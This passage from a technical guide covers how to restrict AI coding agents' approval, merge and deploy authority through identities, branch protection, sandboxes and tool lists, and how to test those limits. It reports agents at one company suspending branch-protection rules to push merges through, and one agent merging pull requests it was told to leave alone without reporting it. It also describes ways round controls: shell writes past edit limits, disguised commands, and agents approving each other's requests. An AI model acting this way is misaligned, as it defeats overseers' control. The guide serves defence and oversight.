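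The lead made some of his account's approval decisions himself and told an agent to pass them on. He left others to agents he had assigned to review critically. The 71 approvals therefore don't prove that nobody reviewed the changes, but he kept no record of who made each decision, so nobody can now tell his decisions from the agents'. By the end of the study, 43 of the 71 changes had reached production.

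The other 192 merges had an engineer's approval, but Manji had no transcripts from the engineers' machines. Two engineers answered a survey. One said that review agents read the changes, ran the tests and drafted the reviews, after which the engineer checked the findings and decided what to post. Asked whether they read and understood every changed line, the two rated themselves three and four out of five. Both said that review mattered when they tested a change against something outside it, such as real data or boundary values. Because there were only two respondents and both report to the study's author, their answers are only illustrative.

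GitHub's approval record was not designed to show what the approver understood. As Farrag and Saber (2026) point out in *Where Accountability Lives*, an approval shows only that someone with authority performed an act. They examined 121 archived documents covering four coding tools and the terms of seven providers, and found no artifact in the documented workflows that would show whether users had done the checking that providers' terms require.

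### What the rules at Bashi AI missed

The six merges that failed the test after 3 October were all on unprotected branches. Agents had built a redesign as a stack of eight pull requests, each branched from the one below. On 14 October, an engineer approved all eight within ten minutes. An agent then merged the upper seven, from the top down, in 58 seconds.

Each merge changed the head of the pull request below it, so six pull requests were merged with approvals of earlier revisions. Tests on the new revisions began about 8 to 11 minutes after the merges, and all passed.

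This broke no rule, because the company protected only its main and production branches. Before the combined change merged into main, GitHub voided the engineer's earlier approval, the engineer approved the new revision, and the test passed. But that final approval covered 1,325 changed lines in 56 files, and nobody can tell from the records how closely the engineer read them. The history also attributes all seven quick merges to the technical lead.

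Protection did not help with conditional approvals either. On 16 October, just after the study's cutoff, an engineer approved two pull requests "with one precondition", a fix for a figure that would otherwise pass as valid. GitHub counted both as ordinary approvals, and both changes went into the product through the lead's account without the fix. The engineer later opened a separate pull request to fix one of them. The engineer would have requested changes instead under the theatre's rule that a conditional approval counts as a block.

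On 19 August, an agent merged two pull requests and opened a replacement for a third, even though it had been told to do research, report back and take no action. The team found out from a routine query, not from the agent's report. The rules in force since October would stop such an agent from merging an unapproved change into main, but it could still merge an approved change it had been told to leave alone.

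The team turned mistakes like this into standing corrections, which later agents read from a file. It wrote 45 between 21 September and 8 October. Most of these, 35, were only instructions for agents to follow. Seven had partial enforcement, and only three had a mechanism that fully enforced them. The exact split is uncertain because a model helped classify the corrections and no second person checked the result.

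The lead's account also had control-plane authority to change branch protection, and agents used it. On 25 September, an agent suspended the rule for administrators about an hour after another agent had applied it, and agents merged nine pull requests before restoring it. In the following week, agents suspended the rules to make individual merges, mostly under an emergency procedure that the team had recorded for a security repair. During the transition period, 17 merges into protected branches lacked the required evidence; 13 received approval afterwards and four never did. Agents made every change to the protection settings that appears in the transcripts.

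While the rules were off, the company's merge script was the only remaining check, and it read a summary status instead of the required test's result. It recorded four merges as passing. Three had failed the test, and the fourth was merged before any test run for it had started.

The counts of merges and approvals are strong evidence about this company, because they come from GitHub's records and, for the lead's account, from transcripts of what the agents did. But they cover only one repository and three people, and the enforced period lasted only two weeks. The author directed the agents, chose which incidents to record and wrote the paper with an AI model's help. He did not measure defects, so nobody knows whether the 71 changes were worse than the rest.

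### Settings for approvals and merges

The most direct remedy is to give each agent its own identity. On GitHub, this can be a GitHub App, which is an identity for software rather than a person. The theatre's builder, reviewer and test controller each get one.

On GitHub, an identity with permission to open pull requests can also submit reviews, so separate identities aren't enough, and the rule that counts approvals has to exclude agents. Manji suggests listing only people in the code-owners file, which records who is responsible for which files. GitHub's *Available rules for rulesets* describes a setting that requires a code owner's approval before a merge. Agents can still comment and review, but their approvals don't satisfy that requirement. If a file has several owners, approval from any one of them is enough.

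The same rules can require approvals from particular teams for particular files, so the theatre could require two approvals for refund code and one elsewhere. The theatre also lists its two developers as owners of the code-owners file. Otherwise, the builder might propose a new owner in a pull request that no owner has to approve.

These settings fail if a developer runs agents under a personal login, as happened at Bashi AI. The theatre's developers therefore approve changes from a browser session that no agent can reach. An agent's note that a developer agreed is not independent evidence, because the agent can write it whether or not the developer agreed.

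Only people should be able to change the protection settings. On GitHub, administrators can edit the rules, as can anyone whose custom role includes that permission. No agent should have either role. The team should also check who can bypass each rule, since the list can include apps. GitHub's older branch protection rules have a separate option that applies them to administrators too (GitHub, 2022). Bashi AI's GitHub plan didn't give API access to the organisation's audit log, so a team with the same limitation needs its own log of every change to the settings.

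Like MewDesign, GitHub can void approvals automatically when the code changes. GitHub saves the set of changes the reviewer approved and voids the approval if that set changes, whereas MewDesign compares the revision itself. GitHub also voids the approval if the common starting point of the two branches moves and brings in new changes.

Voided approvals create extra work. At Bashi AI, GitHub voided 106 approvals on 84 of the 332 pull requests merged after 28 September, excluding the bot's. In 29 cases, the only cause was a commit that brought the branch up to date with main. One engineer described approving the same changes again as "close to zero effort", which also means the second approval adds little. A merge queue, which tests each change in its merged form before letting it in, should reduce the number of these branch updates.

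GitHub also offers a lighter rule that keeps older approvals in place but requires someone other than the last person to push to approve the latest push. GitHub presents this as a compromise for pull requests with many reviewers, and advises voiding stale approvals for teams worried that someone might add unapproved code to an approved change. The theatre has good reason to choose the stricter rule because its builder pushes many times a day.

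Test results need the same protection as approvals, because GitHub warns that anyone with write access to a repository can set the state of any status check. A builder could report a pass for a test that never ran. The team can prevent this by naming one app as the only accepted source for each required check. The merge tool should read that check on the newest revision, as Bashi AI's script has done since its repair. The script's merge request also specifies the revision it checked, which guards against changes pushed after the check.

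Finally, the team has to decide which branches to protect. Protecting every working branch would slow the builder down for little benefit, so Bashi AI's design, which checks the combined change at main, is reasonable. The theatre protects its test, main and production branches. If it wanted evidence for each part of a stack, it would also need to protect each branch in the stack. It can also require a successful deployment to the test environment before a merge to main, and GitHub can enforce this kind of requirement on any branch.

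### What GitHub's own coding agent may not do

GitHub applies several of these limits to its own coding agent, Copilot cloud agent. Only people with write access to a repository can start it, and it can push to only one branch. It can't approve or merge pull requests, or mark its own as ready for review. According to GitHub, a person must review and merge the draft pull requests it creates. Its commits are signed, list Copilot as author and the person who requested the work as co-author, and link to the session log.

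According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, the person who asks the agent for a change still can't supply the required approval. Otherwise, one developer could request a change, have the agent write it and approve the result without involving anyone else. The rule also covers automations, which start the agent on a schedule or after an event, so the person who sets one up can't approve the pull requests it opens.

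GitHub's CI system, GitHub Actions, doesn't run on the agent's code until a person with write access allows it. Since March 2026, administrators have been able to skip this step so the agent gets test results sooner, as GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) explains. But GitHub warns that unreviewed code may gain write access to the repository or reach the secrets stored there. The theatre could skip the step safely only if its CI system held no credential that works in production.

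These limits apply only when GitHub can identify an agent as one. They would not have applied at Bashi AI, where Claude Code acted through a person's account and GitHub attributed its actions to that person.

Since August 2026, GitHub has let Copilot's reviewer automatically review pull requests from bots, including Copilot cloud agent (GitHub, 2026). Since September, it has also let administrators count that reviewer's approvals. A team that turns on both features should test whether Copilot's approval counts on Copilot's own pull requests. The answer matters less if a rule requires a named person's approval.

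Other tools set different limits on what agents can approve and merge. Farrag and Saber studied the documentation of four. GitHub's agent can't merge its own pull request, and a second tool, when running in automatic mode, requires a person to retry the merge. A third only advises human review. The fourth, Cursor, documents a product that approves pull requests below a risk threshold set by the customer, although Cursor's terms make the user responsible for evaluating its suggestions. The study examined documentation rather than teams' practices and has not been peer reviewed.

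### When two people must agree

SLSA's *Source* sets a stricter standard for who counts as a second reviewer. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a specification for protecting software from tampering on its way to users. At Level 4, the highest level for source code, two trusted persons must agree to every change to a protected branch before it is merged. They can be the submitter and one reviewer, or two reviewers.

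SLSA defines a trusted person as a human whom the organisation has authorised to propose and approve changes, so an agent's approval can't count as either of the two that SLSA requires. Approval must cover the final revision, including any edits made during review. It also applies only to a particular context, such as one branch of one repository. Moving reviewed code to another context generally requires a new review, though SLSA makes an exception for well-understood automatic merges.

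It is less clear who counts as the submitter when an agent writes the change. If it is the developer who asked for the change, one other person's approval is enough, and GitHub's rule about the requester produces the same result. If nobody counts as the submitter, two people must review the change. The first reading is more practical, but it assumes that the developer takes responsibility for the code. A developer who typed a one-sentence request and never read the result adds little to a two-person check.

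On either reading, Bashi AI can't show that its 71 agent-submitted approvals meet the standard, because it can't show that a person made the decision.

SLSA allows a permanent exception for a "trusted robot", such as a bot that updates third-party libraries. The organisation must authorise it for explicitly defined contexts, and no single person may be able to influence its identity or code. A builder agent fits this description poorly because it takes on new work every day and anyone who can edit its instructions can change what it does.

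The specification also requires controls to be continuous. If a team switches a rule off, the first revision added while it is off breaks the claim, and the team has to restart it from a later revision. Each of Bashi AI's suspensions that let a change through would have broken such a claim.

The theatre has two developers. When one asks the builder for a change, the other reviews it and approves it for release. The approval identifies the revision that passed the test controller's checks. If main has changed since those checks, the test controller reruns them on the combined code, and the reviewing developer approves the new revision.

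A team of two will sometimes be unable to follow the rule. Suppose cancellations start charging customers twice on a Saturday night and one developer is on a flight. The other can return to the last approved release, which needs no new code. If that doesn't work, the developer personally suspends the rule, writes down the reason, releases the fix and switches the rule back on. The record-keeper then lists the change as unreviewed every day until the second developer has read it, so that it doesn't stay unapproved, as emergency merges at Bashi AI did.

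## Enforcing the limits outside the model, and testing that they hold

The theatre has decided which agents may block, deploy, merge and release. Each decision takes effect only if a program refuses forbidden requests. At Bashi AI, only three of the team's 45 written corrections had a mechanism that fully enforced them. A team can put limits in six places between the model and the thing it might damage.

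### Six places to put a limit

| Where the limit sits | What it stops | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's instructions | Many actions the agent would otherwise try | Anything the model does anyway |
| The harness's tool list | Every use of a tool the agent doesn't have | The same effect through a different tool |
| A policy check on each action | Requests that match a rule | Requests the rules don't recognise, and harmful combinations of permitted requests |
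| The operating-system sandbox | Writes and connections outside a permitted area, largely regardless of how the agent words the command | Damage inside that area, and requests to services it allows |
| The credential's scope | Actions the credential doesn't cover | Misuse within the scope, and any other credential the agent finds |
| The service that performs the action | Requests that break the service's rules, whoever sends them | Harm that the rules permit, and changes to the rules themselves |

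Suppose the reviewer finds the line that keeps cancelled seats off sale. Its instructions to comment and never edit make it less likely to try fixing the line, but they don't prevent it. AWS's guide *Balancing speed and safety* says that written security rules for coding agents likewise influence what the agent produces but guarantee nothing. If the harness provides no editing tool, the reviewer may still be able to make the change through a shell. A policy check might block the command that pushes the code, and a sandbox might confine the change to the reviewer's own copy. If the reviewer's token is read-only, GitHub rejects the push however the reviewer sends it. If the token allows writing, branch protection still keeps the change out of the main version, but it may not keep it off the builder's branch.

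Limits nearer the service are harder to get round because they don't depend on the model or the harness, but they can draw on less information about the task. GitHub can detect that a token pushed to a branch, but not whether the plan called for a change to refunds. A team still needs the earlier layers for limits that depend on context. AWS recommends fixed rules for any condition a team can state as a rule, and a model's judgement for working out what a change is meant to do.

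A policy check that considers one request at a time can also miss harm caused by several requests together. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, argues that such checks need to keep track of what an agent has already done in the session. At the theatre, an agent tracing a fault might be allowed both to read booking records and to comment on a public issue. By doing one after the other, it could publish a customer's address using only permitted requests.

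### Why a reviewer with a shell can still write

Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, gives an example of a restricted research agent in its documentation. The agent has the Bash shell and tools to read and search files, but no dedicated editing tools. It can still overwrite a file by running a two-line Python script in Bash, although Anthropic says it can't edit or write files.

According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's rules against editing a file cover its own file tools, the shell commands it recognises as file commands, and output that a command redirects into a file. They don't cover a script that opens the file directly. The University of Vermont warns in its guidance on Claude Code that the file tools and the shell can both reach the same files, and that a control on one does not automatically cover the other.

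Rules about particular shell commands have a similar weakness. A rule that blocks `git push` matches the usual way of writing that command, but the agent can call the same program in other ways. Anthropic says such a rule "isn't a security boundary around the program" and recommends using a sandbox when the limit must hold.

A sandbox alone doesn't make the reviewer read-only. By default, sandboxed commands in Claude Code can write to the working directory (Anthropic), which holds the reviewer's copy of the code. A reviewer that needs a shell to run tests should therefore work only on the disposable copy described earlier and have no credentials that let it push changes.

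### What the layers stopped in Jing's experiment

Jing measured several of these layers on one system. In his control layer, a planner drafts an action, and a policy gate allows it, refuses it or asks a person. An executor carries out approved actions, and an auditor reviews the log. The gate is an ordinary program that applies 17 rules without using a model. An agent can send it either a shell command or a structured request, which names one operation from a fixed list and gives exact file paths. An approval covers the exact contents of the file that will run and can be used only once.

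He built eight variants, ranging from direct execution with no controls to the full system inside a sandbox, and prepared 313 cases. These included 54 ordinary tasks, 74 openly dangerous operations, 122 attempts to disguise a dangerous operation, 31 attempts to change an approved action or misuse an approval, and 32 deliberate faults such as a missing policy file. Five of the disguised operations could never have run, so he calculated attack success on the other 117. The table shows the five variants easiest to compare.

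| Variant | Disguised attacks permitted, of 117 | Attack success | Ordinary tasks wrongly denied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct execution | 115 | 98.3% | 0% |
| Rules applied to the command's text | 51 | 43.6% | 0% |
| Full control layer | 36 | 30.8% | 0% |
| The same, plus a check that the approved file is unchanged | 36 | 30.8% | 0% |
| The same, plus the sandbox | 9 | 7.7% | 11.1% |

The rule check stopped 64 attacks and the sandbox stopped another 27. A set of changes that included an audit log and stricter error handling stopped the other 15. Jing's title refers to separation of duties, but his results don't let us determine how much of the improvement came from dividing the roles.

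The file check guards against changes made after a command is approved, much as a version-bound approval does for a pull request. With the check, the system blocked 90.3% of cases involving such changes, up from 61.3%. The check made no difference to disguised commands because it isn't designed to detect them.

The 7.7% figure comes partly from a simulation, because Jing ran only some of the cases in the real sandbox. Of the 94 attacks he ran there, 66 gave a usable result, and five of those (7.6%) took effect. The two rates are close, but the simulation had predicted none of those five. Three deleted files inside the agent's own workspace, and stray files that the agent had created contaminated a fourth result. The fifth deleted a file on another drive, outside the workspace, with no sign that the sandbox had refused.

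The evidence that the sandbox helped is stronger than the evidence for that exact rate. Jing ran the same 88 attacks with the real sandbox on and off. Forty-five took effect only with it off, and none took effect only with it on.

The 11.1% is six of the 54 ordinary tasks. The gate allowed work in a temporary folder, but the sandbox allowed writing only in the working directory, so the sandbox refused some tasks that the gate had approved. A team can avoid these denials by giving both layers the same list of allowed folders.

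Jing also tested instructions alone, telling Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Astra to require explicit approval before any dangerous action. Each model judged 150 cases five times. Together, the models permitted 78.1% of the dangerous operations and 94.7% of the disguised ones.

Jing counts a request for confirmation as permission in those two headline rates, on the assumption that no person is present and the agent approves its own request. But a model that stops to ask is following its instructions, so the rates overstate how often these models would go ahead if somebody were there to answer. They are more relevant to an unattended pipeline in which one agent can answer another's request. The models were also inconsistent, with all five judgements of a case agreeing in only 48.7% to 71.3% of cases, depending on the model.

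The comparison between instructions and the control layer is approximate, because the models judged a smaller sample of cases. Jing is the paper's only author, he ran the tests on one Windows computer, and the paper has not yet passed peer review. He also excluded collusion between agents, which is a serious omission for a pipeline like the theatre's. According to an industry analysis he cites, agents can get round the rule that a person can't approve their own request by routing requests through each other.

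### Which of MewDesign's limits had a mechanism

Pang and colleagues list how MewDesign enforced each of its main controls. The table condenses their list.

| Control | What enforced it | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of one exact revision | A program checked the approver, the wording, the revision and whether the pipeline had already used the approval | New code could arrive between the check and the merge |
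| Scope and prohibited actions | A written contract, plus a limited set of tools and environments for each phase | Some prohibitions had only the contract |
| Evidence from CI and the running system | Programs looked up the checks and inspected the running version | Data could arrive late or not at all |
| One writer per task | An agreement that every agent would check for a lease and respect it | Two agents could still write at once |
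| No agent releases to production | A workflow that left the merge and the release to people | It did not cover a compromised human account |

Only the lease depended entirely on agreement. The list of prohibited actions relied partly on agreement and partly on program checks. Pang and colleagues warn that even these checks were part of the agents' own workflow logic, and that nobody had proved them correct or made them tamper-proof.

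They call the production boundary strong, but that depends on the permissions of the personal GitHub account the agents use and of its token. If the account can merge to the production path, only the harness and the agents' instructions stop them from doing so. Giving the agents an account without that permission would block those merges even if the harness failed or the agents ignored their instructions.

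A list like this is useful for any pipeline. The theatre can add a column to its authority table naming the program that blocks each prohibited action. A blank means that only the instructions prevent the action.

Neither this list nor Jing's experiment measures how much damage role limits prevent in a working pipeline. Jing tested prepared actions rather than having agents build and release software. A controlled comparison would give the same models the same tasks under two sets of permissions, then count the harmful actions and released defects. None of the studies at MewDesign, Bashi AI or the healthcare practice made that comparison. Pang and colleagues suggest comparing one long-running agent with several separate ones, and deliberately introducing faults such as ambiguous approvals and deployment requests that succeed without changing anything.

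### Allow-lists and deny-lists for unattended agents

The principle of fail-safe defaults favours an allow-list, which names what an agent may do, over a deny-list, which names what it may not. But allow-lists are awkward for an agent that works overnight, because there is no one to ask when it needs a command that isn't on the list.

One project switched from allow-lists to deny-lists because an agent stalled whenever it needed an unlisted command, such as a test runner. *feat(agentic): run loop workers under bypass + per-role deny guardrails*, by the developer xuwang, describes the change. The project runs four roles on Claude Code: a resolver that edits code, a reviewer, an integrator that merges, and a reporter. It switched every agent to a mode that skips permission prompts and gave each role a short deny-list. The reviewer, integrator and reporter may not commit or push code, redirect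 the repository to a different server, or use the editing tools. xuwang confirmed that Claude Code still blocked a forced push and the editing tool in this mode.

The change solved the stalling, but the new lists leave gaps. xuwang concedes that a read-only role could still alter files through the shell, but considers this harmless because the role works on a throwaway copy and never pushes. However, the settings block only the usual form of the push command. The integrator merges without pushing, through a script that calls the repository's server. The deny-lists don't mention that script, so the reviewer could also use it to merge if the script and the reviewer's token allow it. A role without its own token uses a shared one, so a missing token file could give the reviewer more authority than anyone intended.

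Allow-lists can also be too broad. The project's old list for the reviewer permitted every `make` command. `make` runs whatever the repository's makefile contains, so a builder that can edit the makefile can decide what the reviewer runs.

For unattended work, the allow-list is still the better default, because an agent that stalls on an unlisted command does less harm than one that runs a command nobody thought to prohibit. A team can reduce the stalling by listing whole jobs instead of individual commands. The theatre's test controller doesn't need a shell if it has one tool that deploys an approved revision to the test environment and another that runs the release checks.

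The builder is harder to restrict this way because the commands it needs are unpredictable. The theatre lets it run any command inside a sandbox that contains no production credentials and allows access only to listed websites and branches. Deny rules still help prevent common mistakes, such as a forced push. Anthropic likewise says to use the mode that skips permission prompts only in isolated environments, such as containers.

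An unattended agent also needs a rule for what to do after a refusal. In xuwang's earlier documentation, the rule was to set the task aside and exit. Without such a rule, an agent may look for another way to finish, as PocketOS's agent did when it found a token meant for something else.

### Settings for a read-only reviewer and a test-only controller

In Claude Code, a short file defines each agent. This one defines a reviewer with no shell, using fields from Anthropic's documentation:

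```yaml
---
name: code-reviewer
description: Reviews one revision against its approved plan
tools: Read, Grep, Glob
---
Compare the revision with the approved plan.
Report each defect with the line of the plan it violates.
```

The `tools` line is an allow-list, so the reviewer can only open files, search their contents and find them by name. Anthropic gives a similar example of a documentation reviewer with only Read and Grep. The reviewer returns its findings as text, and the harness records them on the pull request, so the reviewer needs no GitHub token.

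If the reviewer should run tests, the team adds `Bash` to the list and these settings:

```json
{
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "failIfUnavailable": true
  }
}
```

The second setting turns a missing sandbox into a hard failure (Anthropic).

The test controller needs to act on outside services. Claude Code can connect an agent to a tool server through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for giving models tools. The theatre writes a small server with tools to merge an approved revision to the test branch, deploy it to the test environment, run the release checks and read the logs. None of these tools accepts the name of an environment, so the controller cannot use them to select production.

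```yaml
---
name: test-controller
description: Deploys an approved revision to test and reports the result
tools: mcp__theatre-test__*
mcpServers:
  - theatre-test:
      type: stdio
      command: /opt/theatre/test-deploy-server
---
Deploy the approved revision, run every release check and report the results.
Stop if any evidence is missing.
```

The `tools` line gives the controller every tool from that server and no others. According to Anthropic, defining the server inside the agent's file also keeps it out of the main conversation, so a session that starts the controller as a sub-agent does not get the deployment tools itself. An unattended controller needs permission settings too:

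```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "defaultMode": "dontAsk",
    "allow": ["mcp__theatre-test__*"]
  }
}
```

In `dontAsk` mode, Claude Code refuses any request that would otherwise prompt a person for permission. The controller can still use its listed tools, and it never has to wait for approval.

Kiro, AWS's coding agent, can use the same server. AWS advises giving each MCP server a dedicated, narrow credential instead of the developer's own, and Kiro reads it from the `env` part of `.kiro/settings/mcp.json`:

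```json
{
  "mcpServers": {
    "theatre-test": {
      "command": "/opt/theatre/test-deploy-server",
      "env": { "DEPLOY_TOKEN": "a token for the test account only" },
      "autoApprove": ["deploy_to_test", "run_release_checks"]
    }
  }
}
```

The `autoApprove` line lists the tools that Kiro may run without asking. AWS warns against putting `"*"` there, because that removes the approval prompt from every tool call. The file sits in the repository, so the team must keep the real token out of version control. These settings cover only this server, so if the agent also has a shell, the shell needs its own limits.

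Coding-agent products divide these controls differently. In OpenAI's Codex, for example, the `approval_policy` setting governs approvals, and course slides from UT Austin compare it with Claude Code's permission rules. A team that switches products should rewrite its settings and test them, since settings with similar names may not impose the same limits.

Small mistakes in these files can remove a limit without any error message. Claude Code ignores a field name it doesn't recognise, and an agent with no `tools` field inherits every tool available to sub-agents. If someone types `tool` instead of `tools`, a reviewer meant to be read-only can edit files. Turning on the `memory` field, which lets an agent keep notes between sessions, also enables the Write and Edit tools. xuwang reports that when Claude Code runs unattended, it silently ignores an invalid settings file, including the deny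 rules in it.

The builder must not be able to change these files either. Claude Code detects an edited agent file within seconds and uses the new version the next time it starts that agent. An organisation can instead keep the agent files in a managed settings directory, where they override files with the same name in the repository. The theatre runs each role in its own container and makes that directory read-only to the agents.

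### Why a sub-agent must not inherit release authority

A sub-agent is an agent that another agent starts to do part of its work. Suppose a theatre developer is releasing the cancellation feature from a session that can deploy to production. The deployment fails, the developer asks the agent to find out why, and the agent starts a sub-agent to read the logs. If the sub-agent inherited the right to deploy, it might conclude that an old setting caused the failure, change it and deploy again.

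The developer had authority to release because a person had approved one revision and was watching the result. The sub-agent has only the information from its parent and the logs, which may not include the approval. The production log may also attribute the sub-agent's deployment to the developer, who would then have to explain a release they neither made nor knew about.

Tallam proposes a rule for chains like this one. Each agent that delegates work must pass on less authority than it has. The authority of the last agent in a chain of *n* is then whatever every grant in the chain has in common:

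A = C₁ ∩ C₂ ∩ … ∩ Cₙ

C₁ is the set of actions the person may take, C₂ is what the person grants to the first agent, and so on. The symbol ∩ means "only what appears in both sets". Expired grants don't count.

| Link in the chain | What its grant lists |
|---|---|
| Developer | Read logs, deploy to test, deploy to production |
| Test controller | Read logs, deploy to test |
| Log-reading sub-agent | Read logs |

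The sub-agent can only read logs. If someone mistakenly adds "deploy to production" to its grant, it still can't deploy, because the test controller's grant doesn't include that action. Under plain inheritance, all three would have the developer's full authority. Tallam built a version of the program that makes these decisions, and it reduced authority correctly in every trial. He has not tested the full architecture with live agents.

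The rule also addresses the confused deputy problem, in which a program with little authority gets a program with more to act for it. The theatre's builder can't deploy, but it could write in a pull request that the test controller should "also refresh production". A controller with no authority over production can't carry out that request, even if it tries.

Unless the team restricts it, a Claude Code sub-agent inherits the main conversation's tools, apart from a few that Claude Code withholds. A fork, which is a copy of the conversation, gets exactly the parent's tools. If the main conversation runs in the mode that skips permission prompts, its sub-agents do too, even if their own files specify a stricter mode. When a background sub-agent asks for permission and a person grants it for the rest of the session, the grant applies to the whole session, including the main conversation.

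A team can list the types of sub-agent that an agent may start. The list applies when the agent runs as the main session, but Claude Code ignores it when the same agent runs as a sub-agent. The reviewer and test controller above avoid this problem because their `tools` lines don't include the tool that starts other agents.

It is safer to run the main roles as separate sessions, each with its own account and credential, and to use sub-agents only for help within a role. xuwang's project does this because its roles need separate identities on the server. At the theatre, the developers release from a session that starts no agents. If they want help with a failed deployment, they open another session that can read the production logs but can't deploy.

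### Testing that each limit holds

A product's documentation describes what a limit should do, but a misspelled field or a forgotten token can defeat the limit. Jing found four defects in his own control layer, all by running tests rather than reviewing the design. One let an agent use an approval twice. Another made the system refuse certain valid requests, and these refusals looked like strictness in the overall figures.

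The theatre's authority table also serves as a list of tests. It has 50 cells for agents, six with permissions and 44 with refusals. The team tests all 50, including the six permitted actions, because a broken system that refuses everything would pass the other 44 tests. Each test has four parts.

1. **Start the role exactly as the pipeline starts it.** The test uses the same container, account, credentials and launch command. Claude Code can give the same agent different tools depending on whether it runs in the foreground or the background, so a test in a developer's terminal may not show what happens overnight.
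2. **Attempt the forbidden action on a harmless target.** The target must sit behind the same limit as the real one, but nobody should mind losing it.
3. **Confirm the refusal and its source.** The team checks that the target hasn't changed and that the expected layer refused the request.
4. **Find the log entry.** It should name the role, the action, the target and the refusal. If the entry is missing or names a different account, the test has failed.

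Some tests for the theatre might look like this:

| Role | Forbidden attempt | Harmless target | What should refuse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Push a one-line change | An unused branch | GitHub, because the reviewer has no token |
| Builder | Merge to main | A pull request that adds a blank line to a notes file | Branch protection |
| Test controller | Deploy to production | The version already running there | The hosting company, because the token covers only the test account |
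| Test controller | Write production data | An empty practice table in the live database | The database's network rule |

The target must be harmless, because the test can do real damage if the limit fails. When Jing first tried to run attacks without the sandbox, two reached the live control layer and deleted a protected file. A check he had set up to catch such changes detected the deletion, and he restored the file.

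As well as asking the agent to try the forbidden action, the team should run a script that sends the request directly, from the same container and with the same credentials. The agent may decline because of its instructions, which leaves the other layers untested. In Jing's sandbox tests, the agent itself refused five of the 94 attacks. For the reviewer with no shell, the script tests the credentials and the network, while a direct request to edit a file tests the tool list.

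One working layer can hide a fault in another. If branch protection refuses the builder's merge, the team still doesn't know whether the policy check would have refused it, so the team tests each layer alone where possible. Anthropic describes such a test for a script that should limit an agent to reading from a database. The tester asks the agent to change a record and looks for the script's own refusal message. On macOS and Linux, the script fails without blocking anything if it isn't marked as executable, and this test would reveal that.

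A test can fail in a way that looks as if the control blocked the attack. Jing describes tests in which the attack never reached the agent, a staged script never ran, or a missing setting produced a "path not found" error. Nothing happened to the target in these cases, so a careless reader would have concluded that the control worked. To catch this, the team repeats the same request from an account that has permission, and if that also fails, the test is broken.

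Logs can also lose records when several processes write to them at once. Before Jing fixed his control layer's log, it lost 9.66% of its records with two processes writing and 31.32% with eight. The theatre's agents all write to a shared log, so the team runs some of the tests at the same time and then counts the entries.

The team repeats all the tests after every change to the configuration, including new tools and tokens, edited agent files, and changes to GitHub's rules or the hosting account. It also repeats them after an update to the harness, because defaults can change between versions. Before version 2.1.238, for example, Claude Code started MCP servers defined in a project's agent files without checking that a person had trusted the folder. The theatre also runs the tests every week, in case somebody has changed a setting without telling the others.

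If a forbidden action succeeds, the team stops agents in that role and revokes the credential involved before looking for the cause. It then searches the logs for earlier uses of the same gap, going back to the last test in which the action was blocked, because the limit may have been missing since then.

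## Weighing the cost of the limits and deciding when to widen them

Even a limit that passes every test slows down some harmless work. If it slows people down enough, they work around it, and the team may end up less protected than it would be under a looser rule. A team therefore needs to know what problems each limit causes and have a safe way to relax any limit that does more harm than it prevents.

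### What the limits cost

One drawback of the limits is that the pipeline refuses some legitimate work. Jing's full system, for example, wrongly denied 11.1% of ordinary tasks. A refusal delays the team by only a few seconds if the agent finds another permitted route, but an agent that stops at eleven at night can lose them a night's work.

Waiting for people can take longer. At MewDesign, the best-documented change took 8 hours 59 minutes to get from a published plan to test evidence, according to Pang and colleagues. Their timestamps show that the plan waited 2 hours 46 minutes for a valid approval and the tested revision waited another 1 hour 10 minutes, so 44% of the total was spent waiting for the two approvals. The rejected approval wording accounted for about two of those hours. Nobody measured how long the decisions themselves took.

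The limits also take work to maintain. Each role needs an account, a credential, instructions and a container. The theatre tests 50 cells of its authority table every week, and a sixth agent would add ten more. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) points out that rules that are too coarse block safe actions, while rules that are too fine become a burden to maintain. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability.

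A team can compare these drawbacks with the loss that a limit prevents. Suppose a person spends ten minutes checking each of 40 production releases a month, or 6.7 hours in total, and a bad release takes 100 hours to fix. The checks save as much time as they take if they prevent one bad release every 15 months, which they can do only if the person actually examines the releases.

### Approvals that people give without looking

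Many developers approve some of their coding agents' actions without close review. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents about seven types of action, such as running destructive commands or reading secrets. It found that 64% often approved at least one type without close review. The share was nearly as high, at 61%, among developers who reviewed code carefully. Half of all respondents agreed that they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. These are self-reports, and a quick approval can be reasonable for a familiar, harmless action.

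Repeated permission requests seem to make people less careful. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 107 practitioners in which 33.6% said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and 20.6% approved them by default.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each saw, while coding, one permission prompt whose command had been replaced with a clearly dangerous one. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were working in a test environment and had less to lose than developers on their own projects. Anthropic also published the result to justify replacing these prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

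People use their judgement when they have something meaningful to judge. In Anthropic's usage data, users reject 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Permission prompts often give them little to judge. Approving `python3 setup.py`, for example, authorises whatever that script contains. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative, with some reports falling into both groups.

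Reducing the number of prompts doesn't solve this by itself. In Yan's experiment, standing rules cut the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9. But people didn't reliably spend less time overall when the time spent writing the rules was included, and the rules blocked less overreach than approving every action individually. It is better to ask rarely and show the effect of the action. A person at the theatre who approves a release should see the changed lines and the test results, not just a deployment command.

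### What Codex Auto-review changes

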